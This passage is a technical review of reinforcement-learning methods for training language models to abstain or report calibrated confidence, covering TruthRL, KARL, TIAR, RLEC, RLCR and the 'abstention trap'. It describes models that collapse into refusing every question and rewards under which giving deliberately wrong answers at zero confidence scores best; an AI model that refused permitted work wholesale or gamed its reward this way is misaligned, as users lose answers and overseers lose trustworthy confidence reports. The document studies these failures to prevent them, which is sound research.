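An operator can also combine the two methods by deriving a score threshold from costs and then testing it on newly graded answers. Because the test covers only one threshold, chosen in advance, 59 released answers with no errors are enough to certify a selective risk below 5%.

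## Training abstention with a reward: the threshold intended and the threshold learned

An operator who controls a model's training can build the threshold into the model instead of applying one to a score afterwards. The usual method is reinforcement learning with a ternary reward, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Ideally, this produces the right threshold even if the model's confidence is inflated, but in practice training can produce a different threshold or a model that abstains on everything.

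### What a perfectly trained model would do

Suppose the decision to answer depends on some internal signal s, and write q̄(s) for the share of training questions with that signal on which the model's answer is right. A policy that fully maximises the reward answers when

q̄(s) > λ / (1 + λ)

This is Chow's rule, with the observed success rate in place of the true probability. The signal doesn't need to be calibrated, because the reward depends only on whether answers are correct. In the invented test with scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 and a 3-point penalty, the ideal policy answers only at 0.95, the same result as raising the score threshold to 0.90. If accuracy were lower at 0.95 than at 0.85, the policy could learn to answer only at 0.85, which no single cutoff can do.

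The correction applies only to questions like those in training. If a signal of 0.95 goes with 88% accuracy on the training questions but 60% on a new topic, the model will still answer the new questions and lose an average of 0.6 points on each.

Training a model to decide when to answer also can't supply information missing from the signal it uses to decide. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, describe a case where a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and 20% on the rest. With a 4.5-point penalty for wrong answers, the threshold for answering is about 82%. A model that could tell the two kinds of question apart perfectly would answer half of them, for an average reward of 0.225 points per question. With a strong but imperfect signal, the best policy answers 46.9% of questions and scores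 0.199, while with a weak signal it answers 3.5% and scores 0.005.

### TruthRL and a threshold of 50%

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a 1-point penalty, which implies a threshold of 50%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. For comparison, they trained other copies with a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. With retrieved documents in the prompt, Llama's results on CRAG were:

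| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The ternary reward cut the number of wrong answers by more than half and increased the number of correct ones. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method got right, the model abstained 84.5% of the time.

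These results don't reveal the effective threshold, because average accuracy says little about the least certain answers. A better clue comes from an experiment in which Wei and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining and kept the other two rewards at 1 and −1:

| Reward for abstaining | Intended threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
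| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 removed answers to 9.7% of the questions. Correct answers fell by 6.1 points, so about 63% of the lost answers would have been right. That is between the two intended thresholds, as expected. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed answers to 8.6% of the questions, but correct answers fell by only 1.1 points, which suggests that about 13% of the lost answers would have been right. A model with a 25% threshold should already have withheld those answers. These estimates are rough because the three models were trained separately and may also differ in what they get right.

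Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but they scored all three models with that reward, which favours the model trained on it. If abstaining earns 0.5, the model trained with that reward scores 0.516 per question, against 0.492 for the neutral model, which was trained with 0. But the model trained with −0.5 scores lower than the neutral model even under its own payoffs, 0.231 against 0.252.

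### The same reward in different models

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the abstention reward for two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They used four-option medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA and added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Intended threshold | Granite: correct | Granite: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: abstained |
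|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Granite should abstain more than Qwen at any given threshold because it was less accurate. Before training, and without the option to abstain, it answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.5% for Qwen. When trained with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite abstained on every question, but this lowered its score only slightly. Under the same scoring, the version trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining would have scored 0.324 per question, compared with 0.30 for never answering. The test set had only about 100 questions, so this difference could easily be chance.

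The learned threshold also depended on how the model had been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned one copy of Granite on examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, had been replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, its abstention rate rose from 3% to 73% as the reward for abstaining increased from −0.5 to 0. They fine-tuned another copy on examples in which they had replaced answers only where the original model had been wrong. After reinforcement learning, that copy abstained on 4% to 8% of the questions at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1.

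A model that rarely abstains before training may not learn to abstain. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite initially abstained 0.03% of the time. With eight responses per problem, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention, so the reward for abstaining almost never had an effect. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite got 34% of the problems wrong and abstained on none.

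Fine-tuning on examples of abstention solved this problem but could create the opposite one. The copy fine-tuned to abstain where Granite had been wrong went on to abstain on 44.4% of the mathematics problems at a reward of −0.5 and on 96.1% at a reward of 0. At a reward of 0, it answered only 1.9% of the problems correctly, although the original model had solved about half. So it was probably withholding many answers that were more likely to be right than wrong.

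### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced excessive abstention to the mix of responses in the groups early in training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with the same rewards as TruthRL. In most groups that contained both abstentions and answers, all the answers were wrong. Abstentions in such a group score above the mean, so the update favours them before the model has had much chance to get better at answering.

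With 64 questions per update, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention. Every response then received zero reward, so learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Batches of 128 and 256 questions made the early fall in accuracy less severe.

Their remedy makes the reward for abstaining depend on whether the group contains a correct answer. An abstention earns −1 if it does and 1 if it doesn't, while a wrong answer earns −1 in either case. In an initial stage, they use this reward for only half the data. In the other half, correct answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0, so groups without a correct answer have no effect.

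| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen, ternary | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL also changes the threshold. An answer with probability q of being right earns 2q − 1 on average. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight are all answers with the same q. An abstention earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)⁷. Answering is better when q > (1 − q)⁷, which is true when q is above about 20%. The threshold rises if some of the other responses are abstentions, because the group is then less likely to contain a correct answer.

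The results for Qwen are consistent with a lower threshold. It answered 33.5 more questions per 100 than with the ternary reward, but only 43% of the additional answers were right. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, its score fell from 6.8 to 2.1 points per 100 questions. For Llama, 60% of the additional answers were right, and the score rose from 23.4 to 26.0. Gao and colleagues report an improvement for both models because they use a different reliability score, which penalises heavy abstention more.

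### Rewarding abstention according to difficulty

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the reward to the group. It estimates q from the share of correct responses among those that attempt an answer, and rewards abstention with 1 − 2q, so abstaining earns 1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds. Pan and colleagues present this as an alternative to the fixed 50% threshold of the ternary reward.

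The threshold is still 50%, however. With rewards of 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers, answering earns 2q − 1 on average. Its advantage over abstaining is

- 2q − 1 with the ternary reward;
- (2q − 1) − (1 − 2q) = 2 × (2q − 1) with TIAR.

Both expressions are zero at q = 0.5. TIAR only doubles the incentive on either side. At q = 0.2, answering is worse than abstaining by 1.2 points instead of 0.6, and at q = 0.8 it is better by 1.2 points instead of 0.6.

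Using this reward directly in GRPO lowered average accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%. On hard questions, the higher reward for abstaining raises the group mean, which reduces the advantage of the few correct answers. Pan and colleagues therefore compute advantages with the ordinary ternary reward, then add 1 − 2q to the advantage of each abstention. In a group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, this raises an abstention's advantage from 0.30 to 0.63. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, it adds 1, which strengthens the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues blame for the abstention trap.

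The measured benefit is small. On AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that includes questions with false premises or missing information, TIAR had a better abstention score than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would still score better on at least 17 datasets more than a third of the time. Each result comes from a single training run of 20 steps. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 54% to 37% with the adjustment at 0.3 of its normal strength but was 55% at full strength, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the method.

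### How group normalisation erases the penalty

When a group contains only two different rewards, GRPO removes all information about how far apart they are by dividing by the standard deviation. This problem appears at higher penalties but is not visible with a 1-point penalty.

Take a group of eight with one answer and seven abstentions, and let r be the reward for the answer. The group mean is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r| × √7 / 8. The answer's advantage is

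(r − r/8) / (|r| × √7 / 8) = ±√7 ≈ ±2.65

with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The size of r cancels:

| Penalty λ | Group mean if the answer is wrong | Standard deviation | Advantage of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.331 | −2.65 |
| 4.5 | −0.563 | 1.488 | −2.65 |
| 9 | −1.125 | 2.976 | −2.65 |

An answer that is right with probability q has an average advantage of 2.65q − 2.65(1 − q) = 2.65 × (2q − 1). This is positive whenever q exceeds 0.5, so the update encourages answering above a 50% threshold, whatever the penalty λ. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average advantage would be 7/8 × ((1 + λ)q − λ), which is positive only when q exceeds the intended threshold, λ/(1 + λ).

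At λ = 4.5, the intended threshold is 0.82. For any q between 0.50 and 0.82, training on these groups teaches the model to answer even though answering loses points on average. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right loses an average of 0.65 points, but its average advantage is +1.06.

He and colleagues prove that the same cancellation occurs in every group with exactly two distinct reward values. If a share f of the responses gets the higher reward, the advantages are √((1 − f)/f) for those responses and −√(f/(1 − f)) for the rest. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 whether the penalty for an error is 0.01 points or 99.

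The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with two right answers, one wrong answer and five abstentions, an abstention has an advantage of −0.21 at a 1-point penalty and +0.19 at a 4.5-point penalty, so the higher penalty encourages abstention instead of discouraging it, as intended.

How far the learned threshold moves therefore depends on how often the model answers. Che and colleagues find that it falls to 0.50 when the model answers a question much less often than once per group. When answers are more common and groups are large, the threshold stays where it was intended. Between 0.50 and 0.82, the update discourages frequent answers and encourages rare ones, so the model settles at an intermediate answer rate.

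For large groups, this rate is proportional to one over the group size, but the constant of proportionality increases with q and can be large. For q = 0.7 and λ = 4.5, enumerating every possible group of eight gives a resting point where the model answers about 70% of the time, although the ideal policy would never answer such a question.

Che and colleagues also tested the theory on rewards from real model answers. They trained a small decision rule on top of Qwen2.5-1.5B and kept the model itself fixed. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 points produced the same updates. Making the groups four times as large moved the changeover between the two regimes by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

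### Why Explicit Risk Thresholding ignored the requested target

The erased penalty helps explain why an early attempt to train one model for every threshold failed. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the method Explicit Risk Thresholding in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1. They prompted the model to answer only if its confidence was above t, and included the scoring rule in the prompt: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. A policy that maximised this reward would follow whatever threshold was in the prompt.

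Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. The model's rates of abstention and error hardly changed with the threshold t. At t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, it still abstained, and its accuracy often fell below that of a model trained with the standard reward. At t = 1, it still gave some wrong answers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

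He and colleagues give a more specific explanation. When they repeated the method with Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and multi-step factual questions, the abstention rates for thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% were almost identical throughout training. Groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer, while groups with a single outcome, which have no effect, became the most common. Most updates therefore did not depend on the size of the penalty.

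This also explains the abstentions at t = 0. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, training pushes the model towards abstaining exactly as strongly at a threshold of 1% as at 99%. Since the push is the same at nearly every threshold, little in the model's training teaches it to behave differently at t = 0.

Some changes in the reward still have an effect after normalisation. TruthRL also used GRPO, and its abstention rate more than doubled as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0.5. The groups with all three outcomes probably explain the difference. Each TruthRL model had a single set of payoffs, so even a weak signal could keep moving it in one direction throughout training. Explicit Risk Thresholding required one model to learn from the same weak signal how to adjust its behaviour to a number in the prompt. He and colleagues drop the division by the standard deviation in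 their own method, RLEC.

### Collapse into complete abstention

A model can still end up abstaining on everything without that division. Che and colleagues show that a ternary reward can cause this even when the penalty keeps its full size.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a question and v the log-odds of answering, which training adjusts. A small change in v changes the expected reward at a rate of

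p(1 − p) × ((1 + λ)q − λ)

The term that keeps the model close to its reference version, known as a KL penalty, pulls v back towards its original value v₀ with a strength of

β × p(1 − p) × (v − v₀)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Both expressions contain the factor p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Once the model has almost stopped answering, the reward gives it hardly any push to start again, and the penalty meant to keep it near its original behaviour fades as well.

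The proof of collapse requires three conditions:

- Average accuracy is below the threshold, so answering every question loses points.
- The decisions on different questions depend on the same internal readout, which has a limited range.
- Abstention is an action that the model can choose during training.

In the mixture of questions with 90% and 20% chances of success, a 4.5-point penalty for wrong answers means that answering an easy question gains 0.45 points on average, while answering a hard one loses 3.4. A model that answers everything loses an average of 1.475 points per question. The ideal policy would answer only the easy questions, but the model can reduce its loss more quickly by answering less often overall. Because the hard questions affect the shared readout much more strongly than the easy ones, training also makes the model less likely to answer easy questions. The model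 may then stop answering before it has learned to tell the two kinds apart.

If every question had its own adjustable probability of answering, training on hard questions would not change how often the model answers easy ones, and with a small enough KL penalty the model would converge to Chow's rule. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, the same mixture doesn't meet the first condition, because its average accuracy of 55% is above the 50% threshold.

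The KL penalty is too weak to rule out collapse in this example. For a model that initially answers 88% of the time, abstaining on every question incurs a KL penalty of β × ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. Since β is typically between 0.001 and 0.05, the penalty is at most about 0.11 points per question, far less than the loss from answering everything.

As the model answers fewer questions, its average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, which looks like steady improvement on the reward curve. An operator would also have to monitor coverage to notice that the model had stopped answering.

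### Testing the collapse in language models

Che and colleagues trained all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's parameters on trivia questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that average accuracy was below the threshold. Each response had to start with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could directly read the probability of answering. To rule out group normalisation as the cause, they compared each reward with an average without dividing by the standard deviation.

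They then followed 500 held-out questions of the kind the model usually got right. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control run showed that the rewards on the hard questions were the cause. It was identical to the main runs except that these rewards had no effect on training, though the KL penalty still applied to the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three repetitions. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the same step in the control, the reward gradient had a size of 108.

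Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed, although it began more cautiously. Given the option to abstain, it initially answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. By step 10 it had almost stopped answering, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median returned to 1.0, but the average recovered only to 0.65, so the model still declined a substantial share of the questions. In the control run, the probability of answering reached 0.93 within ten steps, and the model soon answered everything.

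Collapse is therefore not always permanent, but recovery can take thousands of steps, and training may end first. The theory predicts that the delay can grow exponentially with how sharply the model must separate easy from hard questions before it starts answering again. The experiments included only one 7B run, and the smaller model did not recover within 8,000 steps, so these results can't establish the typical delay.

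Some standard adjustments do not solve the problem. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every response has the same reward and samples new ones. This produces more effective updates per step, but Che and colleagues prove that it does not change the expected push towards abstention per generated response. A bonus for varied responses does not solve the problem either, because it fades as the model stops answering. Reversing the KL penalty would keep some answers, because the reversed penalty grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero. Che and colleagues prefer to require an answer and a confidence report during training, and to apply the threshold afterwards.

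### Why TruthRL and TIAR did not collapse

Che and colleagues consider their findings consistent with the successful results from TruthRL and TIAR. Both methods use a 1-point penalty, which sets the intended threshold at 50%, the same value that group normalisation would move it to. The methods' training questions may also have been easy enough for average accuracy to exceed 50%, especially with retrieved documents.

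The published figures partly support this explanation. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 53% of the CRAG questions it answered with retrieved documents and 47% of those it answered without them. The TruthRL version still answered 55% of the questions without documents. Average accuracy below the threshold makes collapse possible, but whether it happens also depends on other features of the model and its training.

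The results from Jha and colleagues fit the same condition. At an abstention reward of 0.3, the threshold was 65%. Granite, which began with an accuracy of 46.8%, abstained on every question, while Qwen, which began at 67.5%, answered 59% of them. Two models are too few to test the theory, and complete abstention was close to the best available policy for Granite anyway.

A stronger model can also meet the condition if the penalty is high. Claude Fable 5.1 has a positive net score on AA-Omniscience, but under a 4.5-point penalty the same responses would lose 31 points per 100 questions. Che and colleagues argue that training would initially push a model with such a negative score towards abstaining, provided that it already answers only above a sharp confidence cutoff. Nobody has shown that Claude Fable 5.1 has such a cutoff.

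The live experiments leave several common training arrangements untested. They used one family of models, short factual questions, and mixtures deliberately chosen so that answering everything would be poorly rewarded. The models also chose between answering and refusing at the first token, whereas a model that reasons at length and then writes "I don't know" in its own words has no such fixed decision point. The proof is narrower still, because it doesn't cover an ordinary language model in which the same parameters control both whether it answers and what it says. The experiments did use models of that kind, and those models collapsed, but it is unknown whether the same would happen with free-form abstention.

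## Training methods that preserve the intended threshold

Two kinds of training avoid these failures. One keeps abstention as an action and changes the reward so that the size of the penalty still counts. The other removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a rule outside the model applies the threshold afterwards.

### RLEC

He et al.'s method, RLEC, puts a threshold t in the prompt, as Explicit Risk Thresholding does. It omits the division by the standard deviation that erased the penalty in Explicit Risk Thresholding, so a larger penalty leads to a larger update.

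This creates a new problem, because the penalty for a wrong answer, t / (1 − t), grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 1. In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, the penalty at a 10% threshold is 0.11 points and each abstention has an advantage of about 0.056. At 90%, the penalty is 9 points and the advantage is 4.5, which is 81 times as large. A few high-threshold groups can therefore dominate an update and make training unstable.

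RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b is between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns (1 − t)ᵇ, a wrong one earns −t(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹, and an abstention still earns 0. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same positive number leaves the threshold at t for any value of b. With b = 1, the penalties at thresholds of 10% and 90% are 0.1 and 0.9, so the second is only nine times as large.

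The scaling also makes it harder for the model to learn what the threshold means. With b = 0, a right answer earns 1.1 points more than a wrong one at a threshold of 10%, and 10 points more at 90%. With b = 1, the difference is always 1 point, so a group without abstentions produces the same update at every threshold. He and colleagues start with b = 0 so that the model learns early to tell thresholds apart, then raise b steadily to 1 to make later updates more stable.

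The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematics problems and half from a version of HotpotQA in which some of the relevant paragraphs were missing. The threshold was 0 for a tenth of the prompts and a random value up to 0.9 for the rest. On eight tests of mathematics, knowledge and science, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. The same change had almost no effect on models trained with TruthRL or an ordinary correctness reward.

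Averaged across tests, only 81% of the model's answers were correct at the 90% threshold, although at least 90% should have been if it had followed the threshold exactly. Results varied widely between tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy met every target from 0 to 90%. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points. Those targets average 45%, which implies that only about 8% of the model's answers were right.

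### Which changes matter

He and colleagues also trained versions of the 4B model with one part of the method changed. In the table, utility is the average payoff across ten thresholds and eight tests, with payoffs of 1 − t, −t and 0.

| Version | Response to thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% | Utility | Accuracy at a threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b rises from 0 to 1 | Distinct from about the middle of training | 0.153 | 46.6% |
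| b fixed at 0 | Distinct early, but abstention rates fluctuate sharply | 0.161 | 45.7% |
| b fixed at 0.5 | Distinct only after about 400 steps | 0.165 | 45.8% |
| b fixed at 1 | Almost identical | 0.136 | 46.6% |
| Normalisation restored | Almost identical | – | – |

Restoring the division by the standard deviation was enough to make the model insensitive to the threshold again, which supports the paper's explanation of the earlier failure. Doubling the group size to 16 did not fix Explicit Risk Thresholding.

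The evidence for raising b during training is weaker. Keeping b at 0 or 0.5 gave slightly higher utility than raising it. He and colleagues chose the rising schedule mainly because it better preserved accuracy when the model had to answer every question. However, the clearest difference was on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and they trained each version only once.

Dropping the division doesn't by itself prevent the collapse into complete abstention, which can start when answering every question loses points on average. With RLEC's mix of thresholds, a model that answers every training question loses points on average at b = 0 if its accuracy is below about 58%, and at b = 1 if it is below about 41%. The mix includes many low thresholds, where answering still gains points on average, and this may have kept the model from abstaining on every question. Training only on thresholds near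 90% would protect less against the collapse.

### Proper scoring rules

Training a model to report its confidence honestly requires a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the reported probability of being correct, c, equals the true probability, q. The score depends on c and on y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the distance between c and y, and the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. An honest report of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A report of 1 has an average penalty of only 0.3, so this rule rewards overconfidence.

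The Brier score squares the distance instead, which makes it proper. An honest report loses q(1 − q) on average. In the example, that is 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a report of 1. The logarithmic score, which gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also proper. Unlike the Brier score, it has no limit on the loss from a confident mistake.

### From threshold utility to the Brier reward

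The link between the Brier score and average utility, mentioned earlier, also gives a training reward. Suppose a system releases an answer whenever the report c is at least t, with payoffs of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A released answer then earns y − t. For a given report, the system releases the answer at every threshold from 0 to c and abstains at every higher one, so the total over all thresholds is

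∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2

Doubling this gives 2cy − c². Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the result can be rewritten as

2cy − c² = y − (c − y)²

The right-hand side is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier loss. Damani and colleagues use this reward in their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). A reported confidence of 0.8 scores 0.96 if the answer is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. Training with this reward therefore maximises average utility over all thresholds, although no threshold appears in the prompt.

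Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) generalise this result in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They start from payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −t / (1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and give each threshold t a weight w(t). A right answer with stated confidence c then earns the integral of w(t) from 0 to c, and a wrong one loses the integral of w(t) × t / (1 − t) over the same range. They prove that any positive continuous weighting for which the first integral is finite rewards both honest reports and accurate answers. The weighting 2(1 − t) gives the RLCR reward.

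An operator who cares most about high thresholds could give them more weight. With w(t) = 1, a right answer scores c and a wrong one scores c + ln(1 − c). At a report of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 1.40 points, compared with 0.81 under RLCR. In their experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. But the w(t) = 1 reward also lowered accuracy on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On the easiest third of its difficulty scale, accuracy was 33%, compared with 51% for the RLCR reward.

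### Why calibration alone is not enough

A model can be perfectly calibrated by giving answers that are certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. Under the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports its probability q of being right scores −q(1 − q) on average, which is −0.25 at q = 0.5, −0.21 at q = 0.3 and 0 at q = 0. Below 50%, the model can therefore raise its score by answering less accurately and lowering its reported confidence to match. Above 50%, small improvements in accuracy raise the score, but even a 90% chance of being right scores −0.09, less than a deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence.

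A correctness reward can remove this incentive if it is large enough. If a right answer earns k extra points, the expected reward with an honest report is kq − q(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is

k − 1 + 2q

Che and colleagues conclude that k must be greater than 1, so that a more accurate answer always earns more, even when q is close to zero. Damani and colleagues use k = 1, which gives an expected reward of q². They correctly prove that the most accurate answer earns the most, but the slope of q² is zero at q = 0, so a model that has stopped attempting questions gains almost no reward from small improvements in accuracy. For an answer with a 5% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.0025 with k = 1 and 0.0525 with k = 2.

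*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of models that use tools, raises the related concern that, with equal weights, a model that reports zero confidence gets zero reward whether its answer is right or wrong. Zero is the lowest reward for a right answer and the highest for a wrong one. One remedy the paper tests is to multiply the Brier loss by 1/3, which amounts to k = 3. A right answer then gets at least 2/3 of a point, and a wrong one gets at most 0.

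No fixed value of k is enough for the logarithmic score, because its penalty has no limit. With k = 1, a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence near zero scores higher on average than an honest attempt that has less than a 65% chance of being right.

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards. Their data included DeepMath-103K and a version of HotpotQA with two source passages removed at random, which makes some questions much harder.

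| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |

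With either calibration reward alone, accuracy (the share of correct answers) was close to zero on all four datasets, which included BigMath and ordinary HotpotQA. When the correctness reward was present but too small, accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions, as the theory predicts. At the end of training, some responses gave "Unknown" as the answer and 0 as the confidence.

The theory shows when a reward favors failure, but training with such a reward doesn't always cause it. On BigMath and ordinary HotpotQA, the two insufficient correctness rewards caused only small losses. Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse when they combined correctness with the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, though with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. Setting k = 1 preserved accuracy in both studies, so the stricter condition from Che and colleagues is best seen as a safety margin.

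Two other methods protect accuracy. Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of the logarithmic score to about 0.19, so the model has an incentive to fail only when its chance of being right is below about 0.5%, and accuracy hardly changed. Damani and colleagues applied a Brier-only reward just to the part of the response that assesses and reports confidence, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%. Applying the same reward to the whole response reduced accuracy to zero.

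### What training with RLCR achieves

RLCR produced the well-calibrated Qwen2.5-7B model described earlier. That model's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, slightly below the 63.0% of the model trained on correctness alone. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was again almost the same, at 72.7% and 72.9%.

An RLCR model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it reports its confidence, but most of its improvement in calibration came from the reward and not from this extra reasoning. When Damani and colleagues had the model skip the analysis on HotpotQA, its calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the correctness-trained model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

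The size of the benefit depends on the model. For Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. A separate classifier trained to predict whether an answer is right can rank answers better than RLCR. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR, and the two had the same calibration error. But the classifier was a 7B model, so using it means running two large models.

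Training a model to abstain is a poor substitute for training it to report confidence. Damani and colleagues trained one model with a half-point credit for abstaining, then told it never to abstain and to state its confidence. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.31. During training, the model only had to learn whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%, which is little help in judging whether an answer is safe at a threshold of 90%.

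Che and colleagues trained confidence reports with k = 2 on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had made their abstaining models collapse. In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with Qwen2.5-7B ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. Because the model answers every question in training, it keeps getting feedback on which answers are right, even when its confidence is low. However, the researchers used a small linear readout to estimate confidence from the model's internal state after it had read the question, rather than having the model state it in words, so the results may not carry over to RLCR's written reports.

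### Reports that use only a few values

As described earlier, stated confidences cluster on a few values, and a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models gave confidences below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses before training. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values a model produces. If a model reports 0.3 in 1% of its responses, that value appears in about 8% of groups of eight responses, so training seldom shows that 0.3 would have received a higher reward.

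Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR did not eliminate the clustering. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Average calibration can improve in such a model because its reported confidence falls on all answers, without becoming much better at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 responses and assign each a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if not). If the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, a correct response gets a target of 0.65 and an incorrect one 0.15. The training set contains equally many responses for each target value, so the model learns to report the full range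 of confidence. It learns to copy the reasoning only from the correct responses.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.72 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.82 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.86 |

The figures are averages over eight mathematics tests. CalibSFT also improved both measures for four other calibration rewards, so the problem it corrects is not specific to RLCR.

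### RLEC and RLCR compared

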